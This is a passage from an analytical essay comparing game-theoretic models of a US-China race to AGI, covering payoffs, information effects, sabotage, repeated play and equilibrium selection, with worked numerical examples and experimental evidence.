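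They also note that the two countries may have different payoffs, since the United States may be concentrating on developing the most advanced models and China on spreading their use through the economy. Suppose that China would therefore get 7 from coming second, while the United States would still get 4, and that c is 1 for both. China's gain from racing alone is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which is less than c, so it would match American restraint. But the United States gains 1.2, which is more than c, so it races regardless, and China's best reply is to race as well. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, even though only one of the two governments has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma. It leaves the United States with 6 instead of 7 and China with 7.5 instead of 8.5. Proof that Beijing sincerely wanted to slow down would not change this outcome, because the crux is Washington's payoffs, though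 it would be Beijing's if the payoffs were swapped.

Private information adds a new parameter, each government's belief about how worried its rival is. Suppose each government puts c at either 1 or 4, and knows its own view but not its rival's. A government that puts c at 1 always races. A worried government, which puts c at 4, restrains if it thinks there is more than a 30 percent chance that the rival will, because bc must exceed 1.2. If it expects a worried rival to restrain, it restrains when it thinks the rival is equally likely to hold either view, but races when it thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that the rival is worried. So two governments that both fear a catastrophe can race because neither knows about the other's fear, and more research on AI risk wouldn't help them unless it also changed what each believed about the other.

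In *Heterogeneous Players and Specialized Models*, the economist Eric Rasmusen (1992) uses American football to show how much it matters what players know about each other. A team captain can pass the ball or run with it, and he is jealous of the teammates who catch his passes. If the defense knows how jealous he is, he passes about 27 percent of the time. If the defense thinks he may not be jealous at all, he never passes, because his opponents guard against passes more than they need to. Uncertainty can also help cooperation. Rasmusen cites a result by David Kreps and colleagues that in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, a small chance that one player always copies the other's last move can be enough to keep both cooperating until near the end.

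### Choosing payoffs to fit a conclusion

One objection is that a modeler can pick the conclusion first and then choose payoffs that produce it, because changing the two costs in the table, c1 and c2, yields four different games. Jervis, who had used the prisoner's dilemma himself, later complained in *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation* that this kind of work takes preferences as given.

The finance scholar Paul Pfleiderer has described how people then forget assumptions such as these payoffs. In a passage quoted in Foss's *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (2014), someone shows that X follows from certain assumptions, and other people shorten this to "Q shows that X". Anyone who questions the assumptions is told that all models have unrealistic ones, or that X should be taken seriously until data refute it. Pfleiderer calls such a model a chameleon. The RAND paper could easily become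 one, because its title mentions only the prisoner's dilemma and a reader has to open it to find the stag hunt.

Defenders of modeling reply that people who argue in words choose their assumptions just as freely, and that those choices are harder to see. The political scientist Robert Powell, who compares formal models to an accounting standard, gives an example in *The Modeling Enterprise and Security Studies*. John Mearsheimer derives from five assumptions about international politics that states try to maximize their relative power, but he concedes in a footnote that other scholars of the same school disagree. Powell asks how they could disagree if the claim followed from the shared assumptions. The argument must rest on a further assumption, but readers can't tell from the prose what it is.

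The RAND paper shows why this transparency is useful, because a reader can use its payoff table to correct its appendix. Abraham and colleagues write there that chicken can arise if restraint makes a country more likely to arrive first and second place is worth more than first. But with x = 0.7, A = 4, B = 10 and c = 1, the payoffs are 7.2, 7, 6 and 4.8, the same prisoner's dilemma as in the running example, because the two reversals cancel out. With a single positive cost, chicken can't occur in their model. They also write that restraint is the only equilibrium exactly when it makes a country more likely to arrive first, but an advantage to coming second is enough by itself.

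Walt (1999), a prominent critic of formal work, agrees in *Rational Choice and Security Studies* that formal models can make the assumptions behind a conclusion more apparent, but warns that they also make it easier to "bury key assumptions within the model". Both happen in papers on the AI race. The assumption that a second racer adds no danger is easy to find in a table with four cells, but it would be much harder to find in a model with thirty equations, where most officials wouldn't look for it.

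Identifying an assumption doesn't make it true. Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, respond to Pfleiderer that economists should test suspect models against data instead of ruling them out in advance. Nobody can yet test models of a race to AGI against its outcomes, but researchers can sometimes measure the payoffs. During the Cold War, Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, used a survey of the US Senate, answers from people standing in for Soviet leaders, and both governments' public declarations. The results suggested that the nuclear arms race wasn't a prisoner's dilemma, because the two sides saw the payoffs differently. The use of stand-ins is a weakness. A similar study of AI would have trouble reaching decision-makers in Beijing, but even a rough measurement is better than a payoff chosen because it produces the expected game.

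Authors could also report the threshold at which racing stops being the dominant strategy, instead of the name of a game. In Abraham and colleagues' model with x = 0.3, racing is dominant if the harm it adds is less than a fifth of the difference between coming first and second. An official who rejects that conclusion can then say which number is wrong.

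## Why published models of the AI race reach different conclusions

Changing one number in Abraham and colleagues' model turns it from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Other published models make different assumptions about what the players know, what holding back achieves and whether rivals can sabotage each other. Two papers can therefore reach opposite conclusions even if their authors agree about how dangerous AI is.

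### Trading safety for speed

Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. In its model, each team picks a safety level s between 0 and 1 rather than choosing between racing and restraint. The team with the highest capability minus s builds the first AI, and the winner's s is the probability that this AI works. If it works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Otherwise there is a disaster and everyone gets 0. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

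Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, one leads by 0.3, and e is 1, so losing is worth nothing to either team. The laggard can overtake by setting its safety slightly more than 0.3 below the leader's, and it will do so whenever that leaves its safety above zero. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its safety to 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so the closest races are the most dangerous and a leader that is ahead by at least e takes no risk.

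Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can raise the danger. Capabilities in their model are random numbers between 0 and μ, so a high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster in their model is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. It rises to 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42 percent if each team knows both capabilities. A team that knows it is just behind can gain a lot by cutting corners, but one that doesn't know where it stands gains little on average. With five teams, the chance is between 60 and 67 percent in all three cases.

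Even in this model, keeping capabilities secret from rivals can increase the risk of disaster. If e and μ are both 0.5, the risk is 67 percent when two teams know each other's capabilities and 78 percent when each knows only its own.

### What the players know about each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its model of two states, a lead improves a state's chance of winning by an amount that depends on m, the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.5 gives a state a 62 percent chance of winning when m is 1 and a 95 percent chance when m is 6. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the same as Armstrong and colleagues'.

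When m is low, cutting corners on safety achieves little, so both states stay fairly safe. Learning about the rival's capabilities mostly reduces risk in this case, because a state that discovers it is far behind competes less hard. When m is high, a state that discovers it is close behind cuts safety sharply. In the main example, where μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy until m reaches about 6. Above that point, secrecy may not be much safer than openness. For the same μ and enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49 percent under both openness and secrecy.

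Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile program, and the United States, believing it was far behind, built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States, which was close behind, hurried its own satellite program. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Most countries without nuclear weapons know how far behind they are and have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

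The four cases cover each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information, so they illustrate the model but don't test it. A test would need cases chosen without regard to their outcomes. The missile case also fits the model loosely, since the main danger there was a bigger arsenal, while the model is about skimping on safety.

These results concern knowledge of a rival's capability when each side chooses once. Seeing whether a rival has stopped has a different effect. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that develop a technology until they stop for good. If each immediately sees the other stop, there is a level of technology that neither will exceed, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If they find out slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which both race forever and disaster is certain. But when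 firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, finding out faster can also do harm, by tempting each to wait for the other to stop first.

Sharing research findings can slow a race, at least in the model in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three labs progress from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Competing labs take 18 months, while a common limit on research would stretch this to 69. If every lab published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the same pace even without a limit. Real labs publish late and keep some research private. Whether transparency makes a race more dangerous can therefore depend on whether it concerns capabilities, stopping or research.

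### Four worlds

Roussel and colleagues go back to two actions, race and restrain (their word is "pause"). If a country that raced wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its AI. If a country that restrained wins, there is none. They base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers, many of whom gave at least a 10 percent chance to disasters of this size. Four other quantities determine the result:

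- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start. Racing adds the equivalent of 0.15 to a country's capability.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, uses the same scale. At C = 5, a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how often the country that is behind wins anyway. Mathematically it is the inverse of Emery-Xu and colleagues' m.

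With two equal countries, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, each country has an even chance of winning if both make the same choice, but a country that races alone wins 82 percent of the time. Their payoffs are roughly T = 0.695 − 0.123C, R = 0.5, P = 0.425 − 0.15C and S = 0.182 − 0.123C. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when C is below 1.6, a stag hunt from there to about 8.9, and harmony above that. As in the revised version of the RAND model, harmony is possible because a country that holds back while the other races still has a chance of winning, here 18 percent.

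Roussel and colleagues name four "worlds" after their equilibria, or stable outcomes. In Preemption both countries race, in Safe Harmony both restrain, and in Trust they may both race or both restrain. In Subversion the leader restrains and the laggard races, which requires a gap between them. If both countries make the same choice, the formulas in the paper's appendix give the leader a 73 percent chance of winning with a gap of 0.1 and an 88 percent chance with a gap of 0.2, for W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

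| C | Equal countries | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race or both restrain | Both race | Only the laggard races |
| 5 | Both race or both restrain | Both restrain | Both restrain |
| 10 | Both restrain | Both restrain | Both restrain |

A smaller prize or more uncertainty makes restraint easier. For equal countries, lowering the prize W to 0.7 reduces the first threshold from 1.6 to 0.8 and the second from 8.9 to 5.9. Raising the uncertainty σ to 0.2 instead reduces them to 0.8 and 2.2.

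If racing carries a 30 percent risk instead of 15, mutual restraint becomes stable at C = 0.6, but mutual racing remains stable until C exceeds 21. This happens because one number sets both the danger of racing and the speed a country gains from it. Someone who thinks racing is more dangerous, but no faster, would need to use a separate number for each.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formulas one country always wins, even if both restrain, so σ measures luck. Their "moratorium" is therefore closer to a slow, safe contest than to a halt, which matters when asking whether a close race helps.

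### Whether a close race helps or hurts restraint

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched some of the best American ones, and many people in Washington called for a faster race. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, published by Lawfare, argued that the release was instead a reason for the two countries to cooperate. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts nine and a half miles ahead should probably run, but two runners who start together should agree to call it off.

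Roussel and colleagues write that Preemption is "dominant at near-parity", because the temptation to cut corners is greatest there, but their formulas give a more mixed result. Of the three gaps in the table, exact parity is the only one at which mutual restraint is stable when C = 2, and also the only one at which mutual racing is stable when C = 5. A wider gap makes a laggard less willing to restrain itself, because it expects to lose a safe contest, but makes a comfortable leader more willing, because it has little to gain by racing. The value of C up to which racing is the only stable outcome is highest, at about 3.1, when the gap is around 0.13. At exact parity, that value is 1.6.

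The models disagree about parity partly because they make different assumptions about what each country gets if both restrain. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a laggard that is 0.2 behind has a 12 percent chance of winning if both restrain, and with W = 1 it gets nothing if it loses. In Goldstein and Salib's model, both sides survive if both restrain. Suppose we change Roussel and colleagues' model so that mutual restraint freezes the balance of power, which is worth 0.5 to each country. The laggard would then get at most 0.32 by racing alone, so it restrains if the leader does. The leader races unless C is above 2.2, whereas two equal countries can both restrain once C reaches 1.6.

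As Goldstein and Salib say, being equal now makes a truce easier. In both versions, mutual restraint is harder with a gap of 0.2 than at parity, but the country that needs a reason to accept it is the laggard if restraint means a slow contest and the leader if it means a freeze. Salib's later article, *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), appears to concern the laggard. It argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade.

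The two sides also differ about what a small lead is worth. Goldstein and Salib consider a race in which each step ahead is worth more than the last. For example, an AI that is 5 percent better might bring an extra 5 percent of world output, and one that is 10 percent better an extra 20 percent. In such a race, extra effort brings little near a tie. In Roussel and colleagues' model with σ at 0.1, a small lead often decides who gets everything, so extra effort matters most near a tie. Evidence about what a lead of a few months would let a country do could settle more of this dispute than evidence about who is ahead.

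The footrace leaves out the possibility that one runner agrees to cancel and then runs anyway. Both runners would rather cancel the race than run it, but that shows only that R is greater than P, which is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. Goldstein and Salib recognize that each country would worry about the other racing in secret, and propose a joint US-Chinese lab at the frontier and mutual inspection. Their argument for a truce depends on those arrangements working.

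Other work suggests that a laggard just behind the leader may be more dangerous than a tie. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is far behind or only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up, so a closer race raises the danger. A very hostile laggard that is already fairly close skimps on safety to get ahead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Fernández Domingos and Han found something similar in their laboratory race, where players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. The stakes were small, but the result doesn't depend on a modeler's choice of formula.

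### Sabotage and rational restraint

In Root's first game, mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which an AI breakthrough might make possible), repeated play and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the situation less stable. This is true even of repeated play, which can sustain restraint between patient players. The outlook improves only when Root adds cumulative risks from misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems, because these could create conditions for cooperation.

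Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. In what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any state that bids for dominance expects its rivals to sabotage its project. The threat deters a state only if the state can avoid sabotage by holding back. If each country would sabotage the other anyway, as in Root's equilibrium, the threat gives neither a reason to hold back. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, separately objects that neither country could carry out the threat without using nuclear weapons.

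In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two beliefs held by supporters of a race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. They argue that, if both are true, a race makes great-power war and loss of control more likely and also threatens liberal democracy. They conclude that the situation is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. Root also considers decisive weapons, but finds that they make conflict worse. The two analyses differ largely in whether the harm from racing enters the payoffs at the start or only in the last version of the model.

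Martin and Kelly (2026) use the strongest wording. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published by Just Security, they argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. This could mean that each state should restrain itself if the other does, which requires C to be above 1.6 in Roussel and colleagues' model of equal countries. It could also mean that each should restrain itself whatever the other does, which requires C to be above 8.9 in the same model. Governments would need to trust or verify each other only in the first case.

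A state can also have a reason to hold back even when the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing partly on the grounds that it makes opponents more likely to race. This effect is impossible in a game where both sides choose once, without seeing each other's choice. Suppose instead that the rival sees the state's choice first, and holds back 80 percent of the time if the state holds back but only 20 percent of the time if it races. If the payoffs are 4 for racing alone, 3 for both holding back, 2 for both racing and 1 for holding back alone, then holding back is worth 2.6 on average and racing 2.4. This result depends on whether the rival would really respond like this.

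### Which results survive a change of model

| Model or argument | Key assumption | Result | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The best score always wins | Close races are the most dangerous | More luck, or less enmity |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Luck also matters | Openness about capabilities is safer unless small leads decide the race | A more decisive race |
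| Fudenberg and Koh | Firms see each other stop | Development ends at a definite limit | Slow news |
| Roussel and colleagues | Someone wins even if both restrain | Mutual restraint is stable if C is high enough | Restraint that freezes the balance of power |
| Goldstein and Salib | States fear losing and can call off the race | A close race favors a truce | Secret cheating, or small leads that decide everything |
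| Root | States can sabotage each other | Mutual sabotage | Adding cumulative risks |
| Katzke and Futerman | States put survival first, and a race endangers it | A stag hunt | Racing that adds little danger |
| Martin and Kelly | At a minimum, neither state gains by racing alone | Restraint is rational for each | A large enough gain from racing alone |

Gibbard and Varian's test for caricatures checks whether a conclusion also holds in a quite different model. This is a form of robustness analysis, and a result that passes deserves more trust.

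The claim that a larger shared danger favors restraint holds up well across models. For equal countries in Roussel and colleagues' model, mutual racing is the only stable outcome when C is low, both racing and restraint are stable at intermediate values, and only restraint is stable when C is high. Fudenberg and Koh found the same sequence in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, although their players are firms that can change speed at any moment and watch each other's progress. A larger shared danger also favors restraint in Root's last extension. By contrast, the effects of parity and of information about rivals change direction from model to model.

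Agreement between models is weaker evidence when the models are related. Emery-Xu and colleagues generalized Armstrong and colleagues' model, and Roussel and colleagues drew on both. In all three, the race becomes more dangerous, or restraint harder, when losing to a rival is worse. But all three assume that safety work slows development. If that work also made AI systems more useful, a country that cared only about winning might still do it, and all three models would be too pessimistic for the same reason.

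A modeler can sometimes test a shared assumption by dropping it. Armstrong and colleagues, like Roussel and colleagues, assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also tried a version in which the loser's safety matters too. They found that both states then invest less in safety, so the simpler assumption had made the race look safer. Safety can fall by half when neither state knows its capability, enmity is at its maximum, and the two states contribute equally to the danger.

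All of these models of states assume that each country is a single player. Roussel and colleagues list this among their limitations, noting that an American government facing an election may put a short-term advantage ahead of the country's long-term interest. A president might also sign an agreement that companies evade or a successor abandons. Models of competing firms have the same limitation, because they treat each firm as a single player. To learn whether greater danger would still lead to restraint without this assumption, someone would have to model how a divided government makes decisions.

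## Why many equilibria make state behavior hard to predict

Even if every government were a single player and all the payoffs were agreed, analysts might still fail to predict what governments would do, because many games have more than one equilibrium. Myerson (2009) explains why in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*. If a game has only one equilibrium, no other forecast could be generally believed, since at least one player who believed it would gain by doing something else. If a game has two, everyone could believe a forecast of either one and act on it, and the payoffs alone don't show which forecast they will believe.

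### One choice and two stable outcomes

The running example with c = 2 has this problem. It is a stag hunt (T = 6.2, R = 7, P = 5, S = 3.8), so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. A country should restrain only if it is at least 60 percent sure that its rival will too.

A government with no idea what its rival will do might assume that the rival is equally likely to race or show restraint. It then expects a payoff of 5.4 from restraint and 5.6 from racing, so it races. Restraint is riskier, even though both countries prefer mutual restraint, because a country that shows restraint while its rival races gets 3.8, while a country that races when its rival shows restraint still gets 6.2.

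The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called two ways of ranking such equilibria payoff dominance and risk dominance. Mutual restraint is payoff dominant because both countries get more from it. Mutual racing is risk dominant if racing is the better choice against a rival who is equally likely to race or show restraint. In the RAND model, restraint is the better choice only when the rival's probability of restraint is above 1.2/c. The two rankings therefore conflict when c is between 1.2 and 2.4, and both favor restraint when c is above 2.4.

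Thomas Schelling thought people often choose between equilibria using something outside the payoffs. He asked people where and when they would go in New York to meet someone they couldn't contact. According to the American Economic Association, they said they would wait under the clock at Grand Central Station at noon. Any other place would work just as well if both people went there, but Grand Central stands out. Schelling called such a solution a focal point.

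A published forecast could become a focal point too. With c = 2, if both governments believe a forecast that both will race, each has a reason to race. A forecast of mutual restraint would be just as self-fulfilling. If it came true, that would be poor evidence that the forecaster understood the payoffs better than someone who had predicted the opposite.

### What repetition adds

Repeated play lets countries learn about each other, but it usually adds equilibria. Suppose the countries play the prisoner's dilemma with c = 1 every period (T = 7.2, R = 7, P = 6 and S = 4.8), and any violation of restraint leads to permanent racing. A country that races first gains T − R = 0.2 in that period and loses R − P = 1 in every later period, so restraint is an equilibrium if the discount factor δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17.

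That condition is easy to meet, but perpetual racing is still an equilibrium, and so are many mixed patterns. For example, the countries might repeat a three-period cycle in which both restrain for two periods and A races alone in the third. A averages about 7.07 and B about 6.27. At δ = 0.9 this is an equilibrium if any departure leads to permanent racing, because B would rather accept this pattern than get 6 forever. The same pattern with the roles reversed is also an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't even show which country would be favored.

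A player's minimax payoff is the lowest that the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In the example it is 6, since a country can always race. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved that players can sustain any combination of average payoffs as an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game if some mix of outcomes produces it, it gives each player more than its minimax payoff, and the players are patient enough.

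The theorem assumes that players see each other's past actions and that there is no known last round. If there are three or more players, their interests must also differ enough for the group to punish one player without punishing everyone equally. In Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample, three players always receive identical payoffs. Each player's minimax payoff is 0, but no equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4.

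The proof is fairly simple for two players. They follow the chosen pattern until one departs from it. Each then holds the other to its minimax payoff for a fixed number of periods, and then both return to the pattern. If either departs from the punishment, the punishment starts again. A patient player won't cheat, because it would lose more from the punishment than it gained by cheating. It won't skip its part in the punishment either, because that would delay the return to the better pattern. In a prisoner's dilemma, punishing means racing, so the permanent retaliation described above also works. James Friedman had already proved a version of the theorem with that kind of threat.

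### When the game ends with AGI

An ordinary repeated game is an odd model of a race to AGI, because AGI arrives only once. Abraham and colleagues therefore use a repeated model that ends when AGI arrives. In each round, the probability that AGI does not arrive is p. If it doesn't, the countries receive an interim return from ordinary progress in AI and play again. If it does, their payoffs come from the prizes and the shared cost in the one-shot game.

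Suppose first that the interim returns are zero and c = 1. A country that breaks a pattern of mutual restraint gains 0.2 if AGI arrives in that round, but loses 1 if AGI arrives later, after both have begun to race. Restraint can last if p × 1 is greater than (1 − p) × 0.2, or p > 1/6, where p is the chance that the game continues and acts as the discount factor. Restraint can therefore survive unless AGI is more than 83 percent likely to arrive in any given round. But if each country had to pick one action and stick to it until AGI arrived, both would race whatever p was. Restraint is possible in the repeated game because each country can see its rival's choice and respond before AGI arrives.

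Interim returns can reverse the effect of p. Abraham and colleagues point out that a high p favors restraint as long as countries earn more in the meantime from mutual restraint than from mutual racing. They don't pursue the case where mutual racing earns more. Suppose that in each round without AGI, each country earns 1 if both restrain and 1.1 if both race, while a country that races alone earns 1.2. Permanent retaliation then sustains restraint only if p is between about 0.21 and 0.89. At p = 0.95 the countries can expect 19 more rounds without AGI, and the 0.1 they give up in each adds up to more than the shared harm of 1. An official who thinks AGI is far away might therefore be harder to persuade than one who expects it fairly soon. The relevant evidence would be whether skimping on safety makes ordinary AI products more profitable or causes accidents that drive customers away.

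Abraham and colleagues keep p constant, but acknowledge that AGI may become more likely as knowledge accumulates. If both governments know when that change will come, it can undo restraint well before then. In the earlier case with zero interim returns and c = 1, if both are certain that each round from 2030 on will carry a 90 percent chance of AGI, no threat can sustain restraint from 2030 on. The future counts for too little, so both race. The last round before 2030 then works like a known last round, so both race in it too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round back to the present, even if AGI is very unlikely before 2030.

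States can keep restraining themselves even when they know which round is last, if that round, played alone, has two equilibria. Myerson gives an example in which a prisoner's dilemma is followed by a stag hunt. The players can agree to play the good equilibrium of the stag hunt only if both cooperated earlier. The threat to play the bad equilibrium otherwise is credible because that equilibrium is also stable. In the running example, suppose c is 1 for ten rounds and rises to 2 in the eleventh, as the technology becomes more dangerous. A state that races in round ten gains 0.2 but then loses 2 in round eleven, so the threat deters racing if δ is above 0.1. However, racing in every round is still an equilibrium.

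A small doubt about the other side's character can also prevent unraveling, as Kreps and colleagues show with players who might copy their opponent's last move. But Fudenberg and Maskin show that allowing for such doubts doesn't narrow down the outcome. In a long enough two-player game, they can produce any outcome the folk theorem allows by choosing what kind of "crazy" player each side worries about, even if the probability of meeting one is arbitrarily small. An analyst who relies on such doubts therefore needs evidence about exactly what Washington and Beijing suspect of each other.

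### Theories that pick one equilibrium

Some game theorists have tried to remove the ambiguity by adding a rule for choosing among equilibria. In a 1988 book, Harsanyi and Selten set out to identify a single equilibrium for every game from its payoffs alone. Schelling had objected to this kind of project in 1960, arguing that any theorist's rule would be self-enforcing if everyone accepted it. Harsanyi later proposed a different theory in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995). He measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, uses these measures to estimate a "theoretical probability" for every equilibrium, and selects the equilibrium with the highest probability.

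Another approach is the global game, in which chance determines the payoffs and each player observes them with a small error. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) showed that in games with two players and two actions, players must choose the risk-dominant action as the errors shrink toward zero.

Suppose that, with the RAND payoffs, each government estimates c with a small error, equally likely to be in either direction. A government whose estimate is below 1.2 races whatever it expects its rival to do. One whose estimate is just above 1.2 thinks there is about an even chance that its rival's estimate is lower than its own, so it can't be more than about 50 percent sure that its rival will show restraint. At those odds, restraint is worthwhile only if c is at least 2.4, so it races too. The same reasoning then applies to governments with slightly higher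 estimates, up to 2.4. At c = 2, both governments would therefore race, even though both would know that they were in a stag hunt.

The argument stops at 2.4, and both equilibria remain above that value. It could select restraint there only if restraint were dominant at some very high c, which it never is in the RAND model. The result also depends on what the players knew beforehand. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare show that if the players' shared initial estimate is also precise, changing that estimate can select any equilibrium. Two governments that had read the same scientific assessment of AI risk might have such an estimate.

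Evolutionary models replace careful reasoning with trial and error. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, studied populations whose members usually choose the best reply to what others did last time but occasionally change their action at random. In the long run, nearly everyone plays the equilibrium that is harder to disturb. For example, if 100 players face the payoffs of the running example with c = 2, about 40 must switch by chance to move everyone from restraint to racing, while about 60 must switch to move everyone back. The population therefore spends most of its time racing.

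This assumes that random changes are equally common in both situations. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, object that players who already earn the highest possible payoff have little reason to experiment. Their example has the same 60 percent threshold. If the chance of a random change is 1 percent per player when most people race, but less than about 0.1 percent when most restrain, restraint becomes the harder equilibrium to disturb and the prediction reverses. They prove that, by choosing suitable rates of random change, a modeler can obtain any long-run outcome that was possible without random changes.

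Later, van Damme and Weibull (2000) supported the original prediction with a model in which players can reduce their mistakes by making an effort. By contrast, Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, changed how players meet and had them adjust according to how well each strategy had actually performed. Their model selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium, which here means restraint. None of these results helps much in forecasting a contest between two governments, because they aren't a large population and may have only a few chances to learn from mistakes.

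Laboratory results don't settle the matter in favor of either ranking. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, combined data on 970 people from eight earlier stag hunt experiments. By the eighth round of games in which racing was risk dominant, the share of people choosing the cooperative action ranged from 0 to 100 percent across sessions. (The experiments had no story about AI, but the cooperative action corresponds to restraint.)

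In their own main experiment, volunteers played 16 stag hunts side by side in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. One of these games required about 62 percent trust, almost the same as the running example. The share choosing restraint in that game fell from 47 percent in the first round to 20 percent in the last. When other volunteers played the same game by itself, restraint became more common with experience and reached a high level. The payoffs were identical, so an observer who knew only those could not have predicted the difference.

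### History, leaders and expectations

Myerson imagines two islands whose inhabitants play the same stag hunt every day. On one island people expect friendliness and each gets 50, while on the other they expect aggression and each gets 20. The people on the poorer island are just as rational, but any one of them who acted friendly alone would get 0. They need someone with enough authority to change everyone's expectations at once. Myerson considers this a basic function of political leadership, so in his view a theorist who recommends one equilibrium to real players is also trying to lead them.

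His example from international politics is the Athenian attack on Melos, as told by Thucydides. Athens kept control of many Aegean islands partly through its reputation. People could have understood Athens's policy as subjugating every island or only those settled by Ionians, and either understanding could have been an equilibrium. The Melians, who were Dorians, argued for the second. The Athenians believed that the other islanders understood the policy as covering every island and would revolt if Athens spared Melos, so they destroyed it in a costly expedition. A payoff table for Athens and Melos would not have shown which understanding the other islanders shared.

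Myerson similarly argues that a border can keep the peace only if both sides agree where it is, since otherwise each may see the other's defense as an attack. But its location may depend on an accident of history. A US-China agreement on AI would need an equally well understood line between permitted and forbidden development. A model could show that such a line would be stable once both governments recognized it, but to predict where they would draw it, an analyst would need to know about their past agreements, their institutions and their leaders' public statements.

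### Predicting a direction instead of an outcome

Many economists would answer that a model can be useful without picking out one equilibrium, because it can show in which direction a change would shift behavior. They call this comparative statics. In the running example, raising c from 2 to 3 lowers the trust each country needs from 60 to 40 percent, which seems to make restraint more likely.

The equilibria alone don't imply that restraint becomes more likely. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable at c = 2 and at c = 3. In a third equilibrium, each country chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between restraint and racing. Each restrains with probability 0.6 at c = 2 and 0.4 at c = 3, so here a greater danger produces less restraint. To predict more restraint, an analyst has to assume that governments' trust in each other doesn't fall along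 with the threshold, so that more of them have enough trust to choose restraint.

Experiments support that assumption on average. In the last round of the main experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues, 9 percent of volunteers chose restraint in the game that required the most trust (91 percent), and 97 percent did so in the game that required the least (about 24 percent). But restraint didn't always fall as the required trust rose. Half of the volunteers chose restraint in a game that required 80 percent trust, while only 40 percent did in one that required 47 percent. Results also differed between sessions of the same game. In a game that required about 43 percent trust, restraint rose above 90 percent in one session and fell below 20 percent in another.

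A model can also rule out some outcomes. If the payoffs are those of the one-shot stag hunt with c = 2, one country won't keep racing while the other restrains once each knows what the other is doing, because both would want to switch. If c is 1 and both governments have a δ of 0.1, no threat of retaliation can sustain restraint. Both conclusions follow from the model, but they apply to real states only if the payoffs are accurate and governments respond to them.

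The prediction about direction is a weaker one, about frequencies. Among many pairs of rivals in similar circumstances, more should restrain themselves where less trust is needed. An analyst could reasonably tell a government that convincing both sides of a greater shared danger would improve the odds of a pause. She couldn't tell from the game alone whether the odds would rise from 10 to 20 percent or from 60 to 90. And because there is only one race to AGI to observe, seeing both countries race wouldn't prove her wrong.

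## How accurate monitoring must be for restraint to hold

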